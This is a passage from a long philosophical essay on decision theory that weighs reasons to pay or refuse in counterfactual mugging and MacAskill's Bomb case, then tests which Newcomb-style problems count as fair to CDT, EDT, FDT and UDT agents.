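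Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if you choose it after seeing the coin. If it landed tails, the most profitable policy is to pay only on heads, which would bring you $10,000. If it landed heads, the most profitable policy is to pay only on tails. An agent that chooses its policy this way refuses on both sides and again gets nothing. Leong concluded that an agent should evaluate whole policies without first taking account of how the coin landed.

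A commenter objected that correlation explains why you should pay in the two-sided case. You are the same reasoner whichever way the coin lands, so if you pay on tails, you would probably have paid on heads too, and Omega will reward you for that in the real world. This resembles cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma. In Nesov's one-sided case, paying brings you nothing in the real world, so you could consistently refuse there and still pay in the two-sided case.

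EDT shows that this combination is possible. Suppose an EDT agent has seen tails and thinks its probability of having paid on heads is b if it pays now and a if it refuses. Paying is worth −$100 + $10,000b and refusing is worth $10,000a, so it pays if b exceeds a by more than one percentage point. The same agent refuses in Nesov's case, where paying on tails can only lose it money.

Leong conceded that paying in the two-sided case doesn't commit you to paying in Nesov's, and tried to weaken the correlation by raising the price on tails to $200. You might then be willing to pay $100 on heads but not $200 on tails. However, the two choices are still very similar, and the EDT agent now needs a difference of only two percentage points to pay. Even if the change removed the correlation, the reward would still go to you in the branch you are in.

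Leong could see no principled position between ignoring the other branch and giving it full weight, but Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases suggests one. An agent could depart from updateful reasoning only when doing so benefits it in every branch. The two-sided case is all-upside because paying on both sides leaves you better off than refusing on both sides, however the coin lands, whereas Nesov's case is mixed-upside because the gain on heads comes with a loss on tails. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, it is quite possible to construct theories that handle all-upside cases this way without handling mixed-upside ones, and Demski names asymptotic decision theory as an example. The two-sided case is a good argument against always ignoring the other branch, but it doesn't show that you should pay Omega in Nesov's game.

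### Betting on the coin beforehand

cousin_it also suggested a way to turn the payer's higher expected value into a certain gain. Suppose that before the toss, each agent can bet on the coin at even odds. A refuser stakes X dollars on heads, and a payer stakes X − 5,050 on heads, where a negative stake means betting that amount on tails.

| | Refuser | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | X | 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = X + 4,950 |
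| Tails | −X | −100 − (X − 5,050) = −X + 4,950 |

The payer ends up $4,950 ahead whichever way the coin lands. For example, if the refuser doesn't bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the payer receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet. If it lands tails, the payer wins the bet and gives Omega $100. Both results leave the payer with $4,950. They are equal because the stake is half of the $10,100 difference between the payer's two results in the original game.

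A refuser cannot use even-odds bets to come out ahead of a payer on both heads and tails. Such bets move money between the two outcomes without changing the total across them, which is $9,900 for a payer and zero for a refuser. So whatever bets the two make, the payer comes out ahead on at least one outcome.

This answers the objection that the $4,950 is only an average over a real branch and an unreal one, since a forewarned payer can collect it in either branch. But the agent has to know about the game before the toss, which Nesov rules out. Leong pointed out that an agent with that much notice could simply precommit. The bet also doesn't change the final decision. Suppose you bet $5,050 on tails and won. Omega now asks for $100, and you keep your winnings whether or not you pay. Refusing would leave you with $5,050 instead of $4,950, so you would still need some other reason to pay.

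### Caring about the self who saw heads

You might pay because you care about the version of you who would have seen heads. If you value that version's dollar at w times your own, paying $100 so that they get $10,000 is better whenever w exceeds 0.01. One commenter on Leong's two-sided case suggested giving other branches less weight the further back they split from yours. If a branch that split off at the last toss counted for half, the $10,000 would be worth $5,000 to you, and you would still pay.

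Leong objected that caring about selves who never existed is a preference, and an agent might not have it. If an agent could enjoy hammer blows to the head, another could surely lack this concern, and it would be odd to call it irrational for that alone. An agent that does have the concern also faces different payoffs from those in the original puzzle. Paying $100 is no longer a pure loss, because it buys something the agent wants at a good price. That explains why some agents would pay, but it gives no reason to an agent that cares only about its own money.

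Perhaps an agent can count the heads branch without caring about anyone in it. Under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another post by Schmied, one commenter argued that you can judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy without believing in alternate realities. Another added that people similarly use probabilities without believing that every possible result happens somewhere. Schmied asked in what sense a strategy is successful if it leaves the agent who follows it worse off. The commenter replied that it has the best outcomes when the agent varies its strategy in its model. This avoids strange claims about what exists, but a refuser can score acts by their outcomes on tails alone, so a payer still has to explain why the score should include heads.

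### Four motivations that come apart

Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) helps to sort these reasons out. Stastny asks what could lead somebody who doesn't already accept UDT to act as it recommends, and finds four possible motivations:

- You made a general commitment to act as you would have wanted to commit yourself.
- You care about what happens in worlds other than the one you observe.
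- You think you might be in a simulation that Omega is using to make its prediction.
- You reject the updateful theories because of their other faults, and adopt UDT in their place.

The motivations for paying apply in different circumstances. Stastny's tests include whether a motivation works for an agent that is "born into" the problem, with no earlier chance to commit itself, and whether it works for a logical coin, where a mathematical fact such as a distant digit of pi replaces the toss.

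| Motivation | Works without a chance to commit? | Works for a logical coin? | Open to a CDT agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitment | No | Yes, if you committed before learning the fact | Yes, if the commitment can affect the prediction |
| Concern for other worlds | Yes, if you think the other branch may exist | Hard to justify | No |
| Possible simulation | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Rejecting the alternatives | Yes | Only with a reason to give weight to impossible worlds | No, because it means giving up CDT |

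Caring about other worlds gives a CDT agent no reason to pay, because paying on tails doesn't cause anything to happen on heads, but it can give an EDT agent one, because that agent's choice is evidence about what happens on heads. Such concern is harder to defend when the coin is logical. Once you know that a digit of pi is even, you know that there is no possible world in which it is odd, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about what would happen in such a world.

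The simulation motivation has its own problem, even for agents who care about more than themselves. Suppose you want to maximize the number of paperclips. Omega could learn how you decide by simulating an agent that reasons exactly like you but wants staplers. If you might be that simulation, you have no reason to pay to benefit someone who wants paperclips. Stastny thinks this mainly affects CDT agents.

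Nesov's stipulations remove most of the support for the first three motivations. You didn't know about the game in advance, though you might already have made a general commitment. The deterministic coin leaves almost no other world to care about, and Omega's honesty is evidence against your being a simulation. An agent with no earlier commitment and no concern for people who don't exist has only the fourth motivation, which depends on how well UDT compares with its rivals across many other problems. Stastny attributes most of this motivation's strength to the trouble that updateful theories have with uncertainty about who or where you are. Some ways of combining these theories with such uncertainty lead agents to accept sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

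Doubt about which view is right may be enough to make you pay. Suppose you assign probability c to the ex ante comparison being right, and you treat a dollar as equally important on either view. Paying is then better when $4,950 × c is more than $100 × (1 − c), or when c is above about 0.02. Leong mentions a similar figure, a one in fifty chance of being wrong, and accepts that it would be a good reason to pay if you really met Omega. But this reasoning hedges between the two answers, so it doesn't show which is correct.

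## Testing the reasons to refuse

The direct case for refusing uses only what you know when Omega asks. The coin has landed tails, and you can hand over $100 or keep it. If you pay, you will be $100 poorer and nothing you value in the actual world will be better.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) states a principle that supports this reasoning, *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. When the coin lands tails, Nesov's stipulations make you certain of both, so anyone who thinks you should pay has to reject the principle.

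You could object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose. In counterfactual mugging, the main doubt that could give you a reason to pay is whether you are Omega's simulation. With Nesov's payoffs, you can ignore that possibility if you think it is less than about 1% likely.

The principle leads to bad outcomes in other cases. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker never mispredicts. Once you are in the city, you know everything relevant, so paying the $1,000 is a mistake under Guaranteed Payoffs, even though only people who would pay survive. Counterfactual mugging is a weaker objection to the principle, because refusing on tails does leave you richer.

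### Two ways of counting winnings

Nesov asked whether paying is an example of winning. The answer depends on whether you average the winnings over both branches, which favours paying, or count only the branch you are in, which favours refusing.

Soares and Fallenstein hold that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on what they observe, whenever the two methods disagree. They argue that a policy can include acting on every observation, whereas an agent that always conditions can't follow every policy. This shows that a policy selector never has the lower ex ante value, but it doesn't give somebody who has already seen tails a reason to care about ex ante value.

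MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares measure FDT's success in different ways, sometimes by how well FDT agents do over their lives, sometimes by the average result of facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes by performance on "fair" problems, a class that is hard to define. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's critique, proposed expected utility according to the problem's prior as a single measure.

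MacAskill answered with an example about choosing a sandwich. You used to think you preferred avocado, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that if you judge the choice by your prior, you should still choose avocado, which is plainly wrong.

Demski has a good reply. Before you tasted anything, the best policy was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to like, and following that policy now means choosing hummus. As with the closed grocery store, your choice in one situation has no effect on the other, so the ex ante and updated evaluations agree. Judging a policy by the prior therefore doesn't mean ignoring evidence, and critics of paying need a different objection.

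### Rational acts and useful dispositions

You can accept that payers do better on average and still refuse to pay, if you think that $4,950 is the value of being disposed to pay and that decision theory is about which acts are rational. Three critics of FDT take this position, with different degrees of confidence.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) presents objections that Schwarz first raised while refereeing the FDT paper for a journal. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts who will pay with very high but imperfect accuracy, and you will never face a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can't choose to avoid it. He thinks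 you would be insane not to pay the $1, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also accepts that FDT agents do better in one sense. An engineer building an agent to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime would consider which problems it was likely to face, and FDT agents face less blackmail. This consideration doesn't carry over neatly to counterfactual mugging, where the coin decides who hears the request, so payers and refusers hear it equally often. The engineer would build an agent that pays because such agents receive money when the coin lands heads.

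Even then, the engineer might not choose FDT. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, which would also refuse to pay blackmailers. The engineer could similarly get a CDT agent to pay Omega by making it dislike backing out of a favourable gamble more than losing $100. But the agent's payoffs would then differ from those in Nesov's case.

The disposition FDT recommends also isn't always the best one for the agent to have. In another of Schwarz's cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT you should have children. An engineer who cared only about your welfare wouldn't build you to reason this way, because your disposition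 had no effect on your father's choice.

MacAskill uses a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, and a *decision procedure*, the method an agent should use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as keeping the queen back early. On MacAskill's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, while CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, so the theories aren't really rivals. The best procedure also depends on the world the agent lives in and how much it can compute, and for a human it wouldn't look like any of the standard theories.

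MacAskill's alternative is *global CDT*, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else you might evaluate. The right disposition can then produce a wrong act. In counterfactual mugging, this means that before the toss you should want to be disposed to pay, provided your disposition can affect Omega's prediction. But when Omega asks for the money, the right act is to refuse.

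The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, rejects FDT most firmly of the three, calling it "definitely wrong". In one example, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if she predicts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg. Under FDT, you should cut it off when the time comes. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because by then you are already awake. In this example, you have at least had thirty years that you would almost certainly have missed with a different disposition, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails has received nothing. So if you would keep your leg, you have the same reason to keep your $100, and one less reason to give it up.

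Bentham's Bulldog argues that claims about which theory gets you more utility beg the question, because the theories disagree about which kind of utility matters. This is right, but it applies equally to the essay's own remark that CDT and EDT agents end up with more in some of these situations. Someone who judges whole policies already accepts that refusers are richer if the coin lands tails.

The distinction between acts and dispositions doesn't by itself show that you should refuse. A UDT agent also holds that the rational act is the one the best policy prescribes, which makes UDT an *indirect* theory of acts. MacAskill's example of an indirect theory is rule-consequentialism, on which we judge sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. To rule out paying, a critic needs the further premise that we should judge acts directly by their own consequences,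 and defenders of UDT reject that premise. Demski similarly replied that careful distinctions between levels clarify the argument for FDT without blocking it.

### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, called Bomb, makes the certain loss much worse. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from your choice or respond to it.

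A CDT agent compares burning to death with losing $100 and takes Right. So does an EDT agent, since it can see the bomb. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of its decision procedure when it sees the bomb and the note. Let D be the loss, in dollars, that it considers exactly as bad as burning to death.

- If the output is Left, the predictor almost certainly predicted Left and the box is empty. The agent burns only if she made a mistake, so the expected loss is D/10²⁴.
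- If the output is Right, she almost certainly predicted Right, and the agent pays $100.

Left has the smaller expected loss when D is less than about $10²⁶, so the FDT agent takes the box with the bomb in it. This choice depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If she made a mistake once in a million cases, D would have to be less than about $100 million, and an agent that dreaded burning more than that would take Right. One commenter thought you were more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have met an error as rare as the one in the original problem.

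Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. A real bomb then shows that the predictor made a mistake, and even a UDT agent takes Right. UDT gives the troubling verdict, that you should take Left, only if the simulated agent saw the bomb too. You might then be the simulation, and taking Left could save the real agent $100. But an agent that cares only about itself would still take Right, because taking Left would burn it if it were real and gain it nothing if it were simulated. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it.

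Bomb and counterfactual mugging raise the same dispute, because in each you know that following the best policy will now make you worse off. They differ in how you get into that position.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What puts you in the losing branch | A fair coin | The predictor's mistake |
| Chance of ending up there if you follow the policy | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Loss in that branch | $100 | Burning to death |
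| Benefit of the policy in the other branch | $10,000 | $100 saved |
| If the predictor is perfect | You still lose half the time | You never lose |

Taking Left in Bomb is more counterintuitive than paying Omega, but in one respect it is easier for a defender of policies to justify. With a perfect predictor, nobody who would take Left ever sees a bomb. But someone who would pay Omega can expect to face tails half the time, however accurate Omega is, so you can't defend paying by saying that people who pay hardly ever end up in the bad branch.

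Demski compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and now complains that the bet was irrational. The bet was good even though it lost. But the gambler has no decision left to make, whereas in Bomb you can still take Right. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can walk away without paying. Counterfactual mugging is even less like the gambler's case, because you never agreed to bet.

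Demski also holds that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. In Bomb, the process includes the predictor and her error rate, so the branches without a bomb are part of the problem. For a CDT or EDT agent, this history makes no difference once the bomb is visible. The agent faces the same choice as someone who must pay $100 to avoid a bomb that fell from the sky.

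### Treating the predictor as a player

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who defends a version of FDT, argued in 2026 that such verdicts seem less strange when viewed as moves in a game. Some predictors, such as Omega and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, work out what you would do in a situation that may never arise, then act on the answer. Armstrong says you can always redescribe such a predictor as another player who acts in its own interest, based on what it expects you to do.

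In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money at that moment, but a proposer who expects low offers to be rejected will make a better offer.

Armstrong turns Bomb into a case of ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that won't pay wastes the extortionist's time and effort, so the extortionist first predicts whether the company will pay and leaves refusers alone. Once in 10²⁴ cases the prediction is wrong, and a company that never pays loses its data. On this view, the loss results from the same policy that protects the company in every other case. Armstrong adds only the extortionist's effort to MacAskill's story, which gives the predictor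 a reason to spare people who would take Left.

Counterfactual mugging is like betting with a bookmaker who offers excellent odds, but only to people who would pay if they lost. The bookmaker has an obvious reason to care what you would do after losing, and customers who pay up do well overall. Deterrence can't explain why you should pay, because the problem doesn't involve a threat.

Redescribing the predictor this way answers the objection that no sensible person would stick to a policy in a branch where it loses. It doesn't answer Guaranteed Payoffs, because game theorists disagree about the same thing. A strategy is *subgame perfect* if no player would do better by departing from it at any point in the game, including points the players don't expect to reach. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money and follows this standard accepts any offer above zero. The corresponding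 standard for a single agent recommends keeping the $100 on tails. Armstrong accepts that critics still judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and doubts that the word "rational" can settle the dispute. Schmied would describe sticking to the policy as cooperating with your past self.

### Raising the stakes

Many people would give Omega $100 but balk at losing a hand. To see whether the size of the stakes matters, let c be the loss on tails and R the prize on heads, both in units of utility. A refuser compares −c with 0, and a payer compares (R − c)/2 with 0. Multiplying both c and R by a thousand changes neither recommendation.

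The size of the prize relative to what you give up matters if you are unsure which comparison is right. At Nesov's stakes, a credence of about 2% in the ex ante comparison was enough to justify paying. In Leong's version, with your life at stake on heads and your hand on tails, the required credence rises to about 18% if you value your life ten times as much as your hand. If you were only hedging, you could therefore consistently pay the $100 and keep your hand.

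In one commenter's version under *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega demands fifteen murders on tails, and the prize on heads is the secret of building a safe artificial intelligence. This version also harms people who never agreed to the gamble. If you would have rejected the deal before the toss, your refusal afterwards has nothing to do with updating on the coin. The hand example is a better test, because you are the one harmed and you might well have accepted the gamble in advance.

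Outside Nesov's stipulations, a UDT agent would also have to consider the suspicion that it has gone insane. A policy of killing whenever it feels certain that Omega requires it would also make it kill whenever that certainty was a delusion, so the policy could have a terrible ex ante value. One commenter imagined a world where everybody knew Omega and often faced such requests, felt much less uncomfortable about the murders, and concluded that part of the resistance had been social.

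Lowering the stakes in Bomb is just as informative. In this version, a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, Right still costs $100, and the predictor makes a mistake 1% of the time. People who would take Left even after seeing the fine lose $10 on average, while people who would take Right after seeing it lose $99. Once you see the fine, Left still costs you $900 more than Right, so taking it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly as before. If Left now seems reasonable, your horror at the original case came at least partly from the prospect of burning to death.

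### What agreement on the payoffs leaves open

The two sides disagree about whether an act is rational because of what it achieves in the situation you know you are in, or because it belongs to the policy that was best before you learned which situation that was. This disagreement can remain even if they agree on every payoff, on the value of committing beforehand, and on what kind of agent an engineer would build to play many such games.

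Guaranteed Payoffs assumes the first answer, so it can't persuade someone who holds the second. The argument for paying based on the $4,950 expected gain has the same weakness, because it assumes the second answer. The disagreement is about what to do as well as about the word "rational". Even if you called paying the act of a well-designed agent and refusing the act that serves you best now, you would still have to decide whether to give Omega the money.

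## Testing whether a decision problem is fair

Since neither side can win by its own standard, defenders of a theory often argue that its followers end up with more than anyone else. But for any theory, someone can design a problem in which it loses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule is hopeless, but its followers would do best if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could design a similar problem to make FDT lose, and that no theory can beat every rival in every setting.

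Anyone who claims that one theory does better therefore needs to say for which class of problems. People call a problem *fair* when they think doing badly in it counts against the way an agent chooses. They disagree about which problems are fair, and it is easy to suspect each side of picking the class in which its own theory wins.

### Three senses of fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT whenever an agent has accurate beliefs and its payoff depends on nothing except its "behavior in the dilemma at hand". They call such dilemmas fair, and admit that fairness still needs a formal definition. In the manuscript that Schwarz refereed, the wording was "actual and counterfactual behavior", which also covers what the agent would have done in parts of the dilemma that never occurred. Writers on logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT,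 use a broader definition, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on the algorithm that produces them.

These definitions run together three things that are worth keeping apart:

- A problem is *fair in the causal sense* if payoffs depend only on what the agent's act causes, and every agent has the same options.
- It is *fair in the act sense* if payoffs depend only on what the agent does in the situation it faces, whether through causation or through prediction.
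- It is *fair in the policy sense* if payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in each situation, and not on the procedure by which it decides.

Each definition is more permissive than the last, so a problem that is fair in the causal sense is also fair in the other two. Each also suits a particular decision theory. If only the effects of acts matter, a CDT agent with accurate beliefs does at least as well on average as any other agent. An FDT agent has roughly the same guarantee if predictions of its act also matter, and so does a UDT agent if payoffs depend on its whole policy.

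Schwarz objected that which problems count as fair varies with what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT on fair problems. A defender of CDT could accept the kind of dependence that FDT uses and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thought it was peculiar and made to fit FDT.

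### Four questions to ask

You can test a decision problem without first deciding which sense of fairness is right. Four questions, asked in order, show which senses the problem meets.

1. What do the payoffs depend on? Look at the rule that produces them, since a record of who won may reflect luck or the kind of people who happened to play. If the rule involves a prediction, find out what the predictor is predicting.
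2. Could two agents who behave in the same way receive different payoffs? Ask this about their acts in this problem, and then about their whole policies. With a fallible predictor, compare average payoffs.
3. Do all agents have the same options? If some of them can reach a million dollars and others can't, whatever they do, the problem isn't fair in the causal sense.
4. Does the predicted agent have the same information as the real one? If it doesn't, the prediction may not show what the agent would do once it knew the facts.

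The fourth question comes from *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT against Bentham's Bulldog. The post extends the requirement of accurate beliefs to any simulation a predictor runs. The simulated agent needn't know it is a simulation, but it should know what kinds of simulation it might be in.

Some familiar problems fail the second question in their original form. In a footnote to his first presentation of Newcomb's problem, Nozick had the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone she expected to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. Two people who both took only the opaque box could then have different prospects because of how they decided. As a commenter on the 2026 post pointed out, Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar flaw if the driver is an ordinary human who reads faces, because your face shows what you believe you will do. If two hitchhikers would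 both refuse to pay once in the city, the one who sincerely expected to pay would get a lift, while the one who knew they wouldn't pay would stay in the desert.

### Six problems put to the test

The alphabetical prize fails the second question. Suppose you take the first option in the alphabet because you like it best, and your neighbour takes it because it comes first. You both took the same option, but the predictor rewards only your neighbour. If the predictor paid anyone who took that option, whatever their reason, the problem would be fair in every sense, and an agent following any of the standard theories could collect the money.

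A prize for using CDT is unfair for the same reason. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and roving bands who beat up followers of FDT. The examples show that rational agents can end up worse off, which Yudkowsky and Soares also accept. A commenter asked how the demon knows which theory you follow. If it simulates you in something like Newcomb's problem, then the prize depends on your behaviour, and an FDT agent that knew about the demon should take both boxes there, because a billion dollars is more than a million. In reply, omnizoid said that the demon is omniscient, so the prize again depends on the theory itself.

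In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts only which boxes you will take. Anyone who takes the opaque box alone has the same 99% chance of finding a million dollars in it, whether they chose it because of EDT, FDT or a dislike of transparent boxes. The problem is therefore fair in the act sense. It fails the third question, because some people face $1,001,000 and others face $1,000, and nothing they do at that point can change the amount. A defender of CDT who calls the problem unfair is relying on the causal sense.

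Schwarz's Procreation case is harder. In it, you decide whether to have children when your father probably followed FDT. FDT agents have children and are miserable, while CDT agents stay childless and are content. Heighn, who was defending FDT against omnizoid, called the case unfair because it punishes people for following FDT. omnizoid answered that they could follow CDT instead. Heighn replied that the choice was whether to have children, and following CDT wasn't one of the options.

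Whether Procreation is fair depends on where the problem starts. If it starts once you are alive, your happiness depends only on what you do and everyone has the same options, so the case is fair in all three senses and FDT loses on a fair problem. If it starts with your father's choice, your existence is one of the payoffs. Staying childless is then safe for a CDT agent, whose reasoning has no bearing on what an FDT father did. But an FDT agent that supposes its procedure recommends staying childless must also suppose that its father had no children. The same behaviour has different payoffs for the two agents, so the case is unfair in all three senses. You have good reason to include the father if you judge Parfit's hitchhiker from the desert onwards, and to leave him out if you think a decision problem begins with the decision.

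Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a simpler case of the same kind. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule doesn't mention decision theories, but an FDT agent will always be punished and other agents might not be. They would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from a copy of itself, but they don't know a principled way to translate problems in general from one kind of agent to another.

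For Procreation, the natural translation gives every child a father who followed the same theory as the child. A CDT father would have stayed childless, so few CDT agents would exist to benefit from making the same choice. FDT agents would exist but be miserable, which Schwarz stipulates is better than not existing. However, a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that this leads to a regress. Your father had you only because his choice was tied to his own father's in the same way, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he never meant the links to be perfectly reliable, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in his version.

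Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor, so it knows what is in the opaque box before choosing, and taking both boxes then looks better. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but she can work out that an agent of this type will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. A much simpler agent that always takes one box gets the million. If the predictor is right about every agent, agents that behave the same way get the same payoff, and the problem is as fair as Newcomb's. But her computing power is limited, and an agent might decide to take one box only after a calculation too long for her to follow. She might then leave that agent's box empty while filling the box of a simpler agent that makes the same choice, in which case the payoff would depend on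 how easy an agent is to predict as well as on what it chooses.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* offers the last case, *Newcomb's Revenge*, as a counterexample to the claim that people who take one box generally do better. You again face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she worked out that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, since nothing you do in this problem affects the contents. People who would take one box in Newcomb's problem then leave with $1,000, while people who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

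Schwarz thinks Revenge is no more unfair than the original, because in each case the demon favours agents with a certain disposition. But the two problems differ on the second question. In Revenge, two people who take both boxes can leave with very different sums, so the problem isn't fair in the act sense. The words "in the dilemma at hand" also exclude it from Yudkowsky and Soares's class. A closer mirror image of Newcomb's problem would have a demon who fills the opaque box for people she expects to take both boxes in that same problem. An FDT agent would take both and leave with $1,001,000, like everyone else.

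Revenge is still fair in the policy sense, because agents with the same policy for both problems get the same amount. Anyone who prefers the broad definition therefore has to count it, and then the best policy for Newcomb's problem depends on how likely each problem is. Suppose you will meet Revenge with probability p and Newcomb's problem otherwise, and both predictors are perfect. The two policies for Newcomb's problem are worth:

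One box: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + p × $1,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000

Taking one box is better when p is below about 0.4997. A UDT agent whose prior favoured Revenge would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and would be right to do so by its own standard.

The fourth question matters here too. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* works through Revenge for an FDT agent whose simulated counterpart has accurate information about its situation. The counterpart can then choose both boxes when the demon presents it with Newcomb's problem, and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. FDT loses only if the simulated agent believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. A commenter objected that if an agent knows it will really face Revenge, it can tell it is the simulation when it finds itself in Newcomb's problem, so it is a poor guide to what the real agent would do.

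| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Same behaviour, same payoff? | Same options for all? | Same information? | Senses in which it is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for choosing alphabetically | The agent's procedure | No | No | Not relevant | None |
| Prize for using CDT | The agent's theory | No | No | Not relevant | None |
| Newcomb's problem | The act and a prediction of it | Yes | No | Yes | Act and policy |
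| Procreation, starting from the child | The act | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | All three |
| Procreation, starting from the father | The act and what FDT recommends | No | No | Roughly | None |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The act and what a weaker predictor can foresee | Only if she reads all agents equally well | No | Not always | Act and policy, or none |
| Newcomb's Revenge | The act and a prediction about another problem | For whole policies only | No | No, in the version where FDT loses | Policy |

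### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Long before anyone proposed FDT, defenders of CDT had explained why people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem don't get rich. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrationality they predict, irrationality will be rewarded. The philosopher David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." When people who take both boxes make their choice, there is no million for them to take, so they can't have turned it down.

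Lewis then asked whether people who take one box had to accept this moral too. They would have to if a predictor could also enrich people who are irrational under EDT. Suppose he announces that he will leave a million dollars exactly when he expects the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice were taking one box, people who took one box would find the million. Taking one box would then be excellent news, and so rational under EDT. The same contradiction arises if the irrational choice is taking both. If the options were tied, neither would be irrational, so he would never leave the million. Taking both would then be better by $1,000, and the options would not be tied. The problem is therefore impossible unless the reward comes as a surprise. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, in which each side could keep its beliefs about the money without contradicting itself.

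Much the same reasoning applies to FDT. An FDT agent that knows a predictor rewards a certain act has a reason to perform it, so to make the agent lose, you have to reward something other than its act in that problem, such as its theory or its behaviour in another problem. This explains the form of the cases against FDT. It also gives some support to Schwarz's complaint, because an agent that chooses by considering what would follow from each output is bound to do well where payoffs depend only on outputs.

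In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells compares Newcomb's problem with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and grows rich. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000 a month. Blue gives up $1,000 each time and is rich only because the observer favours him. Wells says the same about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from a brain scan, she favours people with a certain neural property, and those people also tend to take one box. You can judge who chose well by comparing winnings only if everybody had an equal opportunity to succeed.

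The comparison with eye colour is a weaker objection to taking one box than it first seems. Blue could switch to taking both boxes and collect $1,001,000 nearly every month, because the observer ignores Blue's choice. In Newcomb's problem, someone who switched to taking both boxes would usually find the opaque box empty, provided the scan picked up the switch. Bluecomb is unfair in all three senses, while Newcomb's problem is unfair only in the causal sense. Wells's condition of equal opportunity amounts to requiring fairness in the causal sense, which is what the two sides disagree about.

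Wells also describes a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, that meets the stricter condition and in which EDT agents seem to do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is plainly foolish. A predictor has guessed whether you will pay, and has set a light according to her guess and the contents:

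- If the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and she expects you to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, she tosses another coin to set the light.

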